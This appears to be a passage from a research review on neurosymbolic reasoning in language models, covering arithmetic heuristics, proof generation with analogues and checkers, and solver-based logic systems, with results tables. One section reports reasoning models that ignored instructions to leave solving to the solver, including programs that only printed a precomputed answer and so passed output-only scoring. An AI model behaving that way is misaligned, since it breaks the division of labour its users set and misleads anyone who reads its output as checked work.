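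They also added the activity of each group of heads to the model as it processed an ambiguous prompt. The prompt mixed pairs of opposites with English words and their French translations, and ended with "salty". Without the added activity, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. Adding activity from the group that affects answers, taken from English pairs of opposites, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. When the activity came from multiple-choice questions about opposites, the same heads instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers to those questions start with one. The format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by between 35 and 54 points, whichever format the activity came from. However, these heads generally had smaller effects, and had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the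 relation.

This need not contradict the results on Llama 3, where Yang and colleagues found that their rule-induction heads were largely the same ones that patching identifies as driving answers. They changed the words and kept the format fixed, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the format. A mechanism can work for any words and still depend on how the question is laid out. Such a mechanism is more general than a memorised case but narrower than a rule in a logic program.

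In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied where a model's analogies go wrong, using questions like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer from the second half alone. When the model answered correctly, they could usually read the relation "author of" from its activity at "Jane Austen" and at "*1984*", but the relation was much harder to find when the model failed.

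Giving the model a first pair from a question it had answered correctly changed its answer in up to 38.4% of the failures. In the remaining failures, Lee and colleagues moved activity between positions to help the relation reach the second pair, which corrected up to 38.1% of them. Even if both maximums came from the same model, about 38% of the failures would remain unexplained. People find it hard to discover the relation but fairly easy to apply it, whereas these models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, often failed to apply it. Retrieving a rule and applying it seem to be separate problems for them.

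### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

Arithmetic has exact rules, so it is a good place to look for such rules inside neural networks. According to Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, earlier research by Nikankin and colleagues instead found a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons responded to narrow patterns, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer that ends in 5. Neither neuron can add, but 85 is the only answer that both favour.

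Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as a bare sum, a word problem and a line of Python. All three formats shared a small set of neurons, and the overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected most errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit that is sometimes in the wrong state.

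The copied activity came from layers where the answer is already readable, so the repair may have worked simply by delivering the answer. It still shows that the model uses the activity of these neurons in much the same way in every format. So a process can be independent of format, like a rule, and still consist of heuristics.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to one unit, but the models seemed to weigh two separate cues: which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. In this example, the number favours 110 cm and the unit favours 1.2 m, which is the right answer. If 110 cm were changed to 130 cm, each cue would still favour the same side, but the right answer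 would be 130 cm.

Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. For lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true difference in size explained 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while the side that each of the two cues favoured explained 76%. Sasaki and colleagues then changed the activity associated with each cue, and the answers moved in the expected direction. A method like this can pass a test full of easy comparisons without including the rule for converting units.

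### Approximate symbols and the need for a checker

McCoy and colleagues think that neural networks come close to being symbol systems but do not contain exact ones. Part of their evidence is a test in which a separate small network tried to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activity at the full stop. It reproduced 71% of complex sentences word for word when given the real activity from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% when given the equation's approximation of that activity. The equation apparently captured the structure that the small network relied on and removed the noise.

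The noise matters for logic, and GPT-OSS's structured representations did not make its inferences sound. The model chose the right conclusion for only 76% of the syllogisms, although the equation matched its representations of them closely enough to preserve that score. A solver given the same premises in formal notation would get all of them right.

Better scores on such tests would not establish soundness either, because soundness concerns every possible input and an experiment covers only a sample. Li and Webb tested most of their networks on 400 prompts. A network that behaves as a rule predicts on all 400 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A checker avoids this problem because it tests each answer separately.

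These studies weaken one argument for a separate logical part, namely that networks cannot represent variables or structure. The results on format also suggest a risk for systems in which a model translates policies for a solver. If the model's representation of a relation changes with the layout of a question, it might formalise the same clause differently after someone rewrites it as a table.

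## Proof-writing experiments that test analogy and checking separately

A checker can reject bad proofs, but a system also needs a source of ideas for good ones, such as the proofs of similar problems. *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (Sultan, Stern and Shahaf, 2025) measured how much similar proofs and a checker help a language model, separately and together. A later revision reports results for four general-purpose models on the same 50 geometry problems.

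### How the geometry system works

The problems come from FormalGeo-7k, a collection of 6,981 problems at about the level of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each has a formal description of the figure, the given facts and the quantity to find, along with a proof that names the theorem behind every step. Proofs may use only theorems from a list of 196. Given a new problem, the system works as follows:

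1. **Abstraction.** It replaces names and numbers with placeholders. "Angle ABC equals 40" and "angle DEF equals 65" both become "angle NAME equals NUMBER".
2. **Prediction of similar proofs.** The new problem has no proof to compare yet. Sultan and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict how similar two problems' proofs are from three numbers: how far the figures overlap, how far the given facts overlap, and whether the goals match. When the network predicted a similarity above 0.95, the true similarity was above 0.6 in 71% of cases. Only 1.3% of all pairs are that similar.
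3. **Analogues and theorems.** The prompt includes the five problems that the network ranks highest, with their proofs. It also lists only the theorems that appear in the proofs of the top 100 problems, about 27 on average.
4. **Checking.** A checker that uses the solver Z3 returns the first error it finds, and the model tries again, up to five attempts in a run.

Shortening the theorem list, as ZORBA did in 1971, risks leaving out a theorem that the proof needs. On 100 sample problems, the short list contained every theorem in the known proof 96% of the time. A list of theorems from 100 random problems was more than twice as long and covered only 88%.

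The version without analogy gave the model five random solved problems and the full list. It still included examples because, in early trials, no model followed the proof notation without seeing some.

### What each part added

These are the percentages of problems for which each model produced a valid proof in one run. Without the checker's feedback, the model had a single attempt.

| Model | Neither | Analogy only | Checker only | Both |
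|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 10 | 48 | 38 | 68 |
| **GPT-5** | 44 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 22 | 48 | 58 | 74 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 28 | 60 | 58 | 78 |

Analogy and the checker each helped every model, but their gains overlap. For Claude, analogy alone added 32 points and the checker alone added 30, but together they added 50 rather than 62. Some overlap is to be expected, since each part leaves fewer failures for the other to fix. Analogy removed at least as large a share of failures with the checker as without it. On a single attempt, it cut Claude's failures from 72% of problems to 40%, a 44% reduction. With the checker, it cut them from 42% to 22%, a 48% reduction. This suggests that the two parts don't just fix the same mistakes.

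The scores don't reflect one advantage of the checker. With analogy only, GPT-5 would give the user a proof for every problem, and 36% of those proofs would be invalid. With the checker, it returns a valid proof or gives up.

Sultan and colleagues also let each system restart from scratch, for up to three runs. Analogy then added less for every model: 28 percentage points for o1 (from 52% to 80%), 14 for Gemini (72% to 86%), and 8 each for Claude (78% to 86%) and GPT-5 (88% to 96%).

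GPT-5 solved 88% of the problems in three runs without analogy, fewer than its 80% success rate in one run would suggest. If the runs were independent, it would fail all three less than 1% of the time and solve 99% of the problems. Instead, it failed ten problems in the first run and solved only four of them in the next two. The propose-and-check arithmetic earlier showed that an average can hide large differences between problems. GPT-5's results fit a model that has about a 91% chance per run of solving each of 88% of the problems and almost no chance of solving the rest, though other mixtures would fit too. The other three models also gained far less from extra runs than independence would predict.

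Analogues helped GPT-5 solve problems that it had repeatedly failed to solve without them. In a single run with analogues, it solved 48 problems, including at least four of the six it had missed in all three runs without them. Two more runs solved neither of the remaining two problems.

The test had 50 problems, so each counts for two points and GPT-5's final gain is four problems. Even if analogues never made GPT-5 fail a problem it could otherwise solve, a result that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. On the same assumption, o1's gain of 14 problems would arise by chance about once in 8,000. When Sultan and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude without analogy on twice as many problems, each score rose by only two points, so the 50 problems seem fairly typical of the dataset.

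### Examples, theorem lists and notation

The system uses analogy to choose both the solved examples and the theorem list. Sultan and colleagues varied the examples and the list separately with two of the models. "Three runs" includes the checker's feedback.

| Solved examples | Theorem list | Gemini, one attempt | Gemini, three runs | Claude, one attempt | Claude, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
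| **Similar** | From similar problems | 48 | 86 | 60 | 86 |
| **Similar** | Full | 30 | 78 | 42 | 78 |
| **Similar** | Random, same length | 32 | 78 | 36 | 74 |
| **Random** | From random problems | 24 | 72 | 28 | 72 |
| **Random** | Full | 22 | 72 | 28 | 78 |

On a single attempt, similar examples added 8 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude, and the well-chosen theorem list added another 18 for each. With three runs, similar examples alone added 6 points for Gemini and nothing for Claude. More than half of the benefit on the first attempt, and all of Claude's benefit after three runs, appeared only with the right theorem list. A random list of the same length did not have this effect, so a shorter prompt alone does not explain the gain. The random list did little harm compared with the full list, although it must often have lacked a theorem that the proof needed. The models may have copied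 theorems from the solved examples instead.

The checker sorts errors into three types. Models most often misused the notation, for example by naming a theorem that does not exist or giving it the wrong arguments. Less often, every step was valid but the proof did not determine the answer. The rarest error was applying a theorem before establishing its premises, such as treating a triangle as right-angled without proving that the angle is 90°. Models usually corrected their notation after seeing the checker's message, but missing premises often persisted. Analogues reduced all three types of error.

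A large part of the difficulty therefore lay in writing the proof down. With analogues, o1 got the right numerical answer to 45 of the 50 problems on its first attempt but wrote a valid proof for only 24. Without analogues, it got the right answer to 45 problems over all its attempts and proved 26. The solved examples probably helped partly by teaching the model an unfamiliar notation, which would make them less useful in a language it already knows well.

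"Analogy" also has a narrow meaning here. The source and target are exercises from the same collection, use the same notation, and often differ mainly in names and numbers. The system compares lists of facts, not how the facts connect. Once placeholders replace the names, "AB is parallel to CD, and CD is parallel to EF" looks the same as "AB is parallel to CD, and EF is parallel to GH", though only the first implies that AB is parallel to EF. The Structure-Mapping Engine would distinguish these because it tracks which object appears in which relation. The study is good evidence about retrieving closely similar problems, but it did not test analogies between distant subjects.

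### What the checker's message is worth

In the geometry table, the "checker only" condition gives models both error messages and up to four extra attempts. Five independent attempts at each model's single-attempt success rate would solve 41% of the problems for o1, 94% for GPT-5, 71% for Gemini and 81% for Claude, all higher than the scores with messages. Real attempts are not independent, so the comparison doesn't show that fresh attempts would have done better. Testing that would require giving the models five fresh attempts without messages.

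Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran that sort of comparison in Lean. They took hard competition problems on which a model had already failed, gave it four new attempts at each, and varied what it saw of the earlier failure. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| What the prompt contained | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
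| **A plain request for a correct proof** | 45 | 34 |
| **The error message** | 41 | 30 |
| **The model's own failed proof** | 18 | 14 |
| **The failed proof and its error message** | 40 | 12 |
| **A failed proof of another theorem** | 42 | 33 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proof, and both often copied it. DeepSeek-Prover repeated the failed proof in 61% of its answers. Adding the error message recovered most of Qwen's loss, mainly where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. No kind of feedback did better than the plain request. Li and Li also ran up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen solved 63% when it started afresh each time and 45% when it could see its recent failures and their error messages, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover solved 75% and 25%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

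Other systems do gain from Lean's error messages. *OProver* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of a set of olympiad problems when it could revise its proofs after seeing the errors, and 15.8% when it spent the same 32 attempts on fresh proofs. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) splits a theorem into smaller goals and has Lean check each step. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved an average of 32 of 60 olympiad-level problems, but only 9 when it could not repair rejected steps. ProofEvolve may gain more than the models in Li and Li's experiment because it keeps every step Lean accepts and rewrites only the rejected one, whereas those models had a whole failed proof in front of them to copy.

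### Similar statements with different proofs

Retrieving analogues by comparing problems works only if similar problems have similar proofs. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,927 theorems from a project in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Across all 1.9 million pairs of theorems, the similarity of their statements correlated only weakly with the similarity of their proofs, at about 0.15.

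An example in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The theorem states that 2ˢ × (m ÷ 2ˢ) is at least m and less than m + 1. The proof has to show that the expression equals m, which requires a lemma (a result already proved) that lets the factors of a product swap places. A search for lemmas that share terms with the theorem instead returns lemmas about powers of 2, because the symbol for them appears twice in the theorem.

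Kozyrev and colleagues trained a network to predict from two statements how similar their proofs would be, much as Sultan and colleagues did for geometry. They then gave a language model the seven most promising proofs from the same file and let it make 12 attempts at each of 300 theorems. These are the percentages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved:

| Length of the human proof | Proofs chosen by shared words | Proofs chosen by predicted similarity |
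|---|---|---|
| **Up to 4 steps** | 58 | 61 |
| **5 to 8 steps** | 28 | 36 |
| **9 to 20 steps** | 16 | 21 |

Weighted by group size, that is a rise from about 38% to 43%. The scores varied by three to five points between repeated runs, so only the middle group shows a fairly clear gain. Kozyrev and colleagues suggest that simple word matching is good enough for short proofs, while long proofs rarely have a very similar proof to copy from. They also tried both methods inside a system that plans, checks and revises its proofs. It proved 33 of 50 theorems with predicted similarity and 31 with shared words, too small a difference to mean much.

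Sun and colleagues had the language model write a plan for the proof before searching, then looked for lemmas and past proofs that fitted the plan. In the example above, a plan that mentions rearranging the product leads to the right lemma. They also had the model review some of its own steps after Rocq accepted them, since a checker accepts any valid step, even one that makes the goal impossible to reach, such as replacing it with a stronger claim that is false. Of 200 theorems, the system proved 118 with word matching and no review, 128 with plans alone, 130 with review alone, and 138 with both. The combined gain was almost the sum of the separate gains. Planning nearly doubled the amount of text the model had to process.

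Those experiments compare one way of choosing proofs with another, so they don't show what examples add over having none. Ye and colleagues compared similar proofs, random proofs and no proofs, with everything else switched off. Qwen3.5-397B had written the 5,546 proofs in their library for other theorems. Given one attempt at each of 744 new theorems, the same model proved 49.5% with no examples, 49.6% with eight random ones and 53.4% with eight similar ones. In nine out of ten cases where similar proofs made the difference, the new proof did not simply repeat one of them.

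The four-point gain is much smaller than the gain in the geometry study. One likely reason is that the model already knew Lean's notation, since random examples did not help it. Another likely reason is that Ye and colleagues removed test theorems that resembled the library too closely, while Sultan and colleagues searched their whole collection for neighbours. Analogy might also help more when problems share parts. Ye and colleagues built an artificial set in which later theorems depended on lemmas from earlier ones, and the full system solved 19.8% when it could reuse its earlier results and 7.3% when it could not.

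*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searches for analogous proofs after each step instead of once at the start. It finds past proofs that reached a similar goal and shows the model how they continued, with the lemma names removed. The researchers tested it on theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel that engineers have proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PROMISE proved 77 of 100 theorems in one group and 36 of 100 in a harder one, while Rango, an earlier system that matches by shared words, proved 57 and 21. With GPT-4.1, PROMISE led 69 to 47 in the first group, but Rango was slightly ahead in the second, 35 to 33.

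It is hard to say how much of this lead comes from better analogues, because the system also searches separately for usable lemmas and explores possible proofs in its own way, and Ahn and colleagues did not test a version without the analogues. They also had to write their own Isabelle version of Rango, which was designed for Rocq. The example they print to illustrate the method involves little analogy, since the retrieved theorem makes the same statement for a slightly different type of program and its proof is identical to the one needed.

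### Searching for lemmas

Searching for a useful lemma differs from searching for an analogue because the model applies the lemma as a rule, and resemblance only affects which rules it sees. The search can still be hard. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1) ÷ (x − 1) cannot be factored into polynomials with whole-number coefficients when p is prime. Lean's mathematical library has a result that settles this almost at once, but it concerns "cyclotomic polynomials", a term that does not appear in the problem. The paper's system therefore sketches a proof first, searches for a lemma to support each step, and revises the sketch if the library has nothing suitable.

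Gao and colleagues connected several search tools to the same proof-writing loop, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a proof and revised it after Lean's errors for up to eight rounds. On 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the loop solved 4 without a search tool and between 7 and 20 with one, and the tool that sketches proofs did best. The two most successful tools supplied lemmas before the first attempt and the others only after a failure, so the gap between having a tool and having none is stronger evidence than the differences among tools. *LeanCat* (2025) reports a similar pattern in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro with a checker solved 7.5% of medium problems without library search and 17.5% with it, and it solved the hardest problems only when it could search.

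Newer models may depend less on retrieval tools. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that proved roughly 200 theorems with each of two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Removing its retrieval component changed the total by at most two theorems, because other parts of the system could usually reach the same proof in another way. Hiding Lean's error messages and the rejected attempts reduced the total by four theorems with one model and five with the other. Gao and colleagues had expected something like the retrieval result, noting that a capable system can reword its searches until one works or prove the missing lemma itself, though the resulting proof may be clumsier than one that uses the library.

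## Experiments that pass the logic to a solver

Translate-and-solve systems use logic to derive the answer, not just to check one. Since 2023, researchers have compared these systems with the same language models reasoning on their own, and the results have changed as the models have improved.

### What Harry learned from *Walden*

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, give an example with two premises: when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The system has to decide whether "Harry gains knowledge" is true, false or uncertain. A faithful translation has one rule and three facts:

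- ∀x,y Person(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ Reads(x,y) → Gains(x, Knowledge)
- Person(Harry)
- Book(Walden)
- Reads(Harry, Walden)

The solver substitutes Harry for x and Walden for y, finds that all three conditions hold, and derives Gains(Harry, Knowledge), so the answer is "true". The answer would be "false" if the solver could derive the opposite, and "uncertain" if it could derive neither.

GPT-4 wrote the rule correctly but gave only one fact, Reads(Harry, Walden). It did not specify that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, so the rule did not apply and the solver returned "uncertain". This answer was correct for the formulas but wrong for the original question. The problem does not state that Harry is a person because every reader knows it. GPT-4 also lost information that a problem did state when it turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the solver could not conclude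 that the man was German.

Reversing a fact is worse than omitting one, because a solver that starts from a reversed fact can derive a false answer through valid steps. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordering puzzle in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and so put Dan on the wrong side of Eve.

### LINC and Logic-LM

LINC has a language model translate each problem ten times, runs a theorem prover on every translation, and takes the most common answer. Olausson and colleagues compared it with the same models reasoning step by step, also with a vote over ten attempts. On 182 problems from FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural English, LINC raised the score of the small open model StarCoder+ from 42% to 56%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 55% to 63%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On ProofWriter,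 whose short sentences come from a program, GPT-4 scored 98% with LINC, about 26 points more than without it.

The gains came from the solver, since they disappeared when the models wrote the formulas and then worked out the answer themselves.

GPT-4 made different mistakes with and without the solver. When LINC answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 alone. But it found only 60% of the true and false answers, compared with 75%, because lost facts led it to answer "uncertain" too often. GPT-4 alone made logical errors. For example, given that students with an F1 visa need a certain permit to work in the US and that Mike needs that permit, it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. A solver would not have applied the rule backwards.

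LINC failed on 29 problems that GPT-4 solved, GPT-4 failed on 24 that LINC solved, and both failed on 21, of which 16 were ambiguous or faulty. A system that always chose the better of the two answers would have solved 161 of the 182, or 88%. A sensible first rule for choosing would be to trust the solver whenever it returns "true" or "false". "Uncertain" is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the premises leave the question open or that the translation lost something.

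Logic-LM uses a different solver for each type of problem. If a translation does not run, the system falls back on the language model's own reasoning. These are the percentages for GPT-4, with the last two columns separating translations that fail to run from those that run but give a wrong answer:

| Problem set | GPT-4 alone, in steps | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
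|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrOntoQA** (facts about invented characters) | 99 | 83 | 100 | 83 |
| **ProofWriter** | 68 | 80 | 99 | 80 |
| **FOLIO** | 71 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| **LogicalDeduction** (putting objects in order) | 75 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| **AR-LSAT** (law school admission puzzles) | 35 | 43 | 33 | 60 |

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that researchers in this area usually report the last two figures separately. The PrOntoQA row shows why, since every translation ran but 17% of the answers were wrong, even though GPT-4 could solve the problems almost perfectly without help. On AR-LSAT, two thirds of the translations did not run, so more than half of Logic-LM's right answers came from the fallback.

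Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the solver's error messages and let it revise its translations. On FOLIO, this raised the share of translations that ran from 80% to 86%, but the share of right answers among them stayed at 80%. Error messages can identify formulas that break the rules of the notation, but not well-formed formulas that mistranslate the text.

The two studies got different results for GPT-4 on FOLIO, where Logic-LM gained eight points and LINC lost three. One likely reason is that Olausson and colleagues let GPT-4 vote over ten attempts when it reasoned alone, while Pan and colleagues took a single answer. Both studies found that a solver helps most with long chains of inference. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's relative advantage over step-by-step reasoning was 7% on problems that needed no inference and 39% on those that needed five steps of inference.

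### The same comparison with newer models

By 2025, solvers no longer helped small models on FOLIO. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) ran LINC with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. All five did better when they reasoned step by step than when they used LINC, averaging 70% against 59%. When the models reasoned about each sentence before translating it, the solver version rose to 65%, which was still lower than the models scored alone.

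LINC's accuracy was steadier, however, when the wording of problems changed. Bansal and colleagues also used 81 problems in which other researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. Models that answered directly lost between 11 and 41 points, while LINC's score changed by less than five points with every model, as one would expect if the solver ignores what the nouns mean. All five models still scored higher on the altered problems when they reasoned in steps than when they used LINC.

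Solvers kept their advantage on problems that need a lot of calculation or search. He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* On logic grid puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house and owns which pet, GPT-4o got 28% right by reasoning in steps and 72% by writing a program for a constraint solver. On school mathematics problems with numbers of up to seven digits, it got 69% alone and 78% with a solver, but with ordinary numbers, reasoning in steps did slightly better. On science questions that depend on unstated common knowledge, it got 82% alone and 27% with a solver.

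The grid-puzzle score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o tended to write programs that spelled out how to find the answer. When He and Wang showed it one example that translated each sentence of a puzzle into a constraint and left the search to the solver, its score rose from 38% to 72%.

None of those models had the long training in step-by-step reasoning that became common from 2025. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared translating problems for a solver with solving them directly. It tested six models on four sets of problems, such as scheduling, where a solver should do best. Translating did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. Accuracy also fell sharply as problems grew, although a longer list of constraints should be far easier to write down than to satisfy.

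### Models that solve the problem before translating it

A follow-up study, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial explanation. It examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompt told each model to write a program that would find the answer, and not to solve the problem itself. In 85% of attempts, the model nevertheless did some of the solver's work in its written reasoning, such as trying meeting times and ruling them out. In most of those attempts, it reached a complete answer before the program ran.

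Those answers were usually right. Among the ones Amonkar and colleagues could check, DeepSeek's were wrong 2% of the time, Qwen's 11% and GPT-OSS's 13%. This leaves a solver little to correct, at least on problems a model can finish. The programs mostly recomputed the answer from scratch, which was redundant.

The exceptions matter more for reliability. About 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of their answer from the reasoning, and 47 only printed it. All 19 programs that printed an answer from wrong reasoning were wrong. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after wrong reasoning, 32% were right, but 37 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. In those 37 cases, the model had probably misread the problem the same way both times, which a solver cannot detect. Scoring only the final output would not distinguish the two kinds of program, because a program that prints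 a correct guess also passes.

Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behavior by only a quarter. Hiding the problem's values removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues replaced details such as when each person is free with placeholders, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. A program written without the values cannot contain the answer, so this also restores the division of labour that justifies the design.

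For models trained to reason, then, the solver's advantage in accuracy has shrunk, and on many short problems the models now do better without it. A solver still helps on some problems. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in this study, gained a great deal from one on the airline baggage questions of Nair and colleagues, though there a stronger model had translated the policy. There is less evidence about the strongest commercial models. Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their developers release at most a summary of the models' reasoning.

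The choice of solver also affects accuracy. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tests the same models with a Z3-type solver and with answer set programming, the approach behind Clingo. In answer set programming, a program can treat a statement as false unless something proves it. The shop's policy of refusing any request that no rule grants is a default of this kind. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 82% over seven sets of problems with answer set programming and 61% with the Z3-type solver. Nearly all of the gap came from three sets that depend on defaults, where the Z3-type solver often returned "unknown". The Z3-type solver did better on the largest logic grid puzzles.

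### Guiding a search that is already formal

When a problem is already in formal notation, there is no translation step to introduce errors, but a neural network can still help by suggesting where to search. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) studied this in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* using syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements of the form "all A are B", "some A are B", "no A are B" and "some A are not B". They gave each network about 40 such statements, with invented words as terms, and a conclusion that followed from some of them. The network had to pick out the statements needed for the proof. A second task was to find a statement that would lead to a contradiction if the conclusion were false.

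They trained two language models on these tasks, the small FLAN-T5 and the much larger GPT-4o-mini, and varied the length of the chains ("all a are b, all b are c, all c are d") that the models saw. These are the percentages of correct answers on the first task:

| Test | FLAN-T5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Short chains, after training on all lengths** | 99 | 98 |
| **Short chains, after training without them** | 84 | 76 |
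| **Long chains, after training on all lengths** | 79 | 83 |
| **Long chains, after training without them** | 80 | 82 |

The models did poorly on long chains, but no worse when they had seen none in training. They did well on short chains unless they had trained only on longer ones. This is odd, because a proof that all a are d through b and c already includes a proof that all a are c. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models could extend a pattern but struggled to break it into parts.

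Some failures were harmless. GPT-4o-mini often listed all the necessary statements plus a few that the proof did not need. Counting those answers as correct raises its score from 76% to about 85%. More seriously, in most of the wrong answers the models invented at least one statement that was not on the list, often because they had mistaken one type of syllogism for another.

These errors cannot damage the hybrid system, because of how it uses the suggestions:

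1. The network picks out the statements it thinks the proof needs.
2. A symbolic prover searches for a proof using only those.
3. If it finds none, it starts again with the full list.

The suggested contradiction only changes the order in which the prover tries the possibilities. A bad suggestion therefore slows the search but never produces an invalid proof or rules out a valid one. ZORBA had the same safeguard in 1971, when it loosened an analogy that had failed to yield a proof.

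Without guidance, the prover needed about 500,000 (10^5.7) steps for a typical proof. With either network trained on chains of all lengths, it needed about 250 (10^2.4). With networks trained without short chains, it needed about 500 steps for GPT-4o-mini and 1,300 for FLAN-T5.

The comparison favors the network in some ways. The prover was basic and chose its steps more or less blindly, so the network would have saved fewer steps with a better prover. The step count also excludes the computation needed to run the network. Finally, every conclusion in the test was provable. When a conclusion does not follow, the prover has to complete the full search regardless of the network's guidance, so the guidance could only add to the work.

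### One network or a separate solver

In the syllogism system, the network and the prover are separate programs. For *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) built one system of this type and one with logic integrated into the network, to see which approach is better.

The integrated system is a network in which every unit learns to act as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". (It is a different design from IBM's logical neural networks.) During training, a unit with inputs a and b computes:

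c = σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄)

The w's are weights that training adjusts, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, Chen rounds the unit's output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. If the rounded output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the unit has become an "and" gate. On a small set of medical records, this network classified 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary network. On a larger set of census records, the two networks were about equally accurate.

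In the separate system, Llama 2 7B writes down facts that seem relevant to a question, a second small model translates them into code, and Clingo derives the answer. Chen tested it on yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained the painter Jackson Pollock. It got 54.5% right, only slightly better than tossing a coin, while Llama 2 got 60.6% by reasoning in steps. Restricting the translator's output to Clingo's grammar cut the share of questions without an answer from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. Most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning. For example, one fact might contain "1519" and another "16th century", which Clingo cannot compare.

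Chen concludes that the separate design is more promising for general reasoning, because people can read the solver's steps and the system keeps the language model's knowledge. This conclusion rests almost entirely on the two examples, which Chen tested on different tasks, with no common score to compare them. The integrated example is a tiny network that classifies records and cannot read a sentence. It lacks a language model's knowledge, but that is little evidence about other integrated designs. A reasoning model that writes its own symbolic notes keeps its knowledge without a separate solver. The argument about readable steps is stronger, though it applies only to the steps after the language model has supplied the facts.

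### Deciding when to use the solver

The systems described so far all handle every problem the same way. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, studied a system that chooses how to solve each problem. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, with Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 questions it had not seen, 25 each of arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. Exact solvers handled the first three types, and the language model handled the word problems.

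The router chooses without using the language model. It replaces the words of a question with labels such as "command", "number" and "operator", so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Four small automata, one for each question type, then read the labels in order and accept or reject the question. Sadhu and colleagues built the automata with a learning algorithm that needs to be told whether particular sequences belong to a type. Phi-4-mini supplied some of these answers, and the researchers used 40 labelled questions to catch mistakes.

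These are the percentages of correct answers:

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned router, long answers allowed** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| **Learned router, short answers only** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| **Phi-4-mini writing programs** | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| **Phi-4-mini with the solvers as tools** | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |
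| **Phi-4-mini alone, short answers only** | 48 | 40 | 53 | 8 | 37.3 |

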